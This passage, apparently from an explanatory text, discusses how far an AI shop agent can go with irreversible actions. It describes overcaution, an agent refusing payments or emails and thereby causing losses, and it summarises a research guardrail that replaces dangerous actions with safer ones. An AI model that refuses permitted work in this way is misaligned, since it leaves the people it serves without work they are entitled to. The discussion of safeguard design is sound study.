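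The shop's agent would do worse than the Sokoban player if it avoided every R4 action. It could keep the price list accurate, but it couldn't email the prices to customers, pay a supplier by instant transfer or publish an advertisement. It is more useful to ask how sure the shop needs to be before the agent takes these actions.

Refusing to act can also cause an irreversible loss. If the agent holds back a tax payment because it can't reverse the transfer, the shop may owe a penalty. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues give the example of a car heading for an obstacle at speed, where an agent that refuses to steer can cause the crash. They propose instead a guardrail that predicts where the agent's actions will lead and replaces a dangerous one with a safer one. They trained it on the outcomes of simulated driving and shopping, where every crash and overspent budget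 could be reset.
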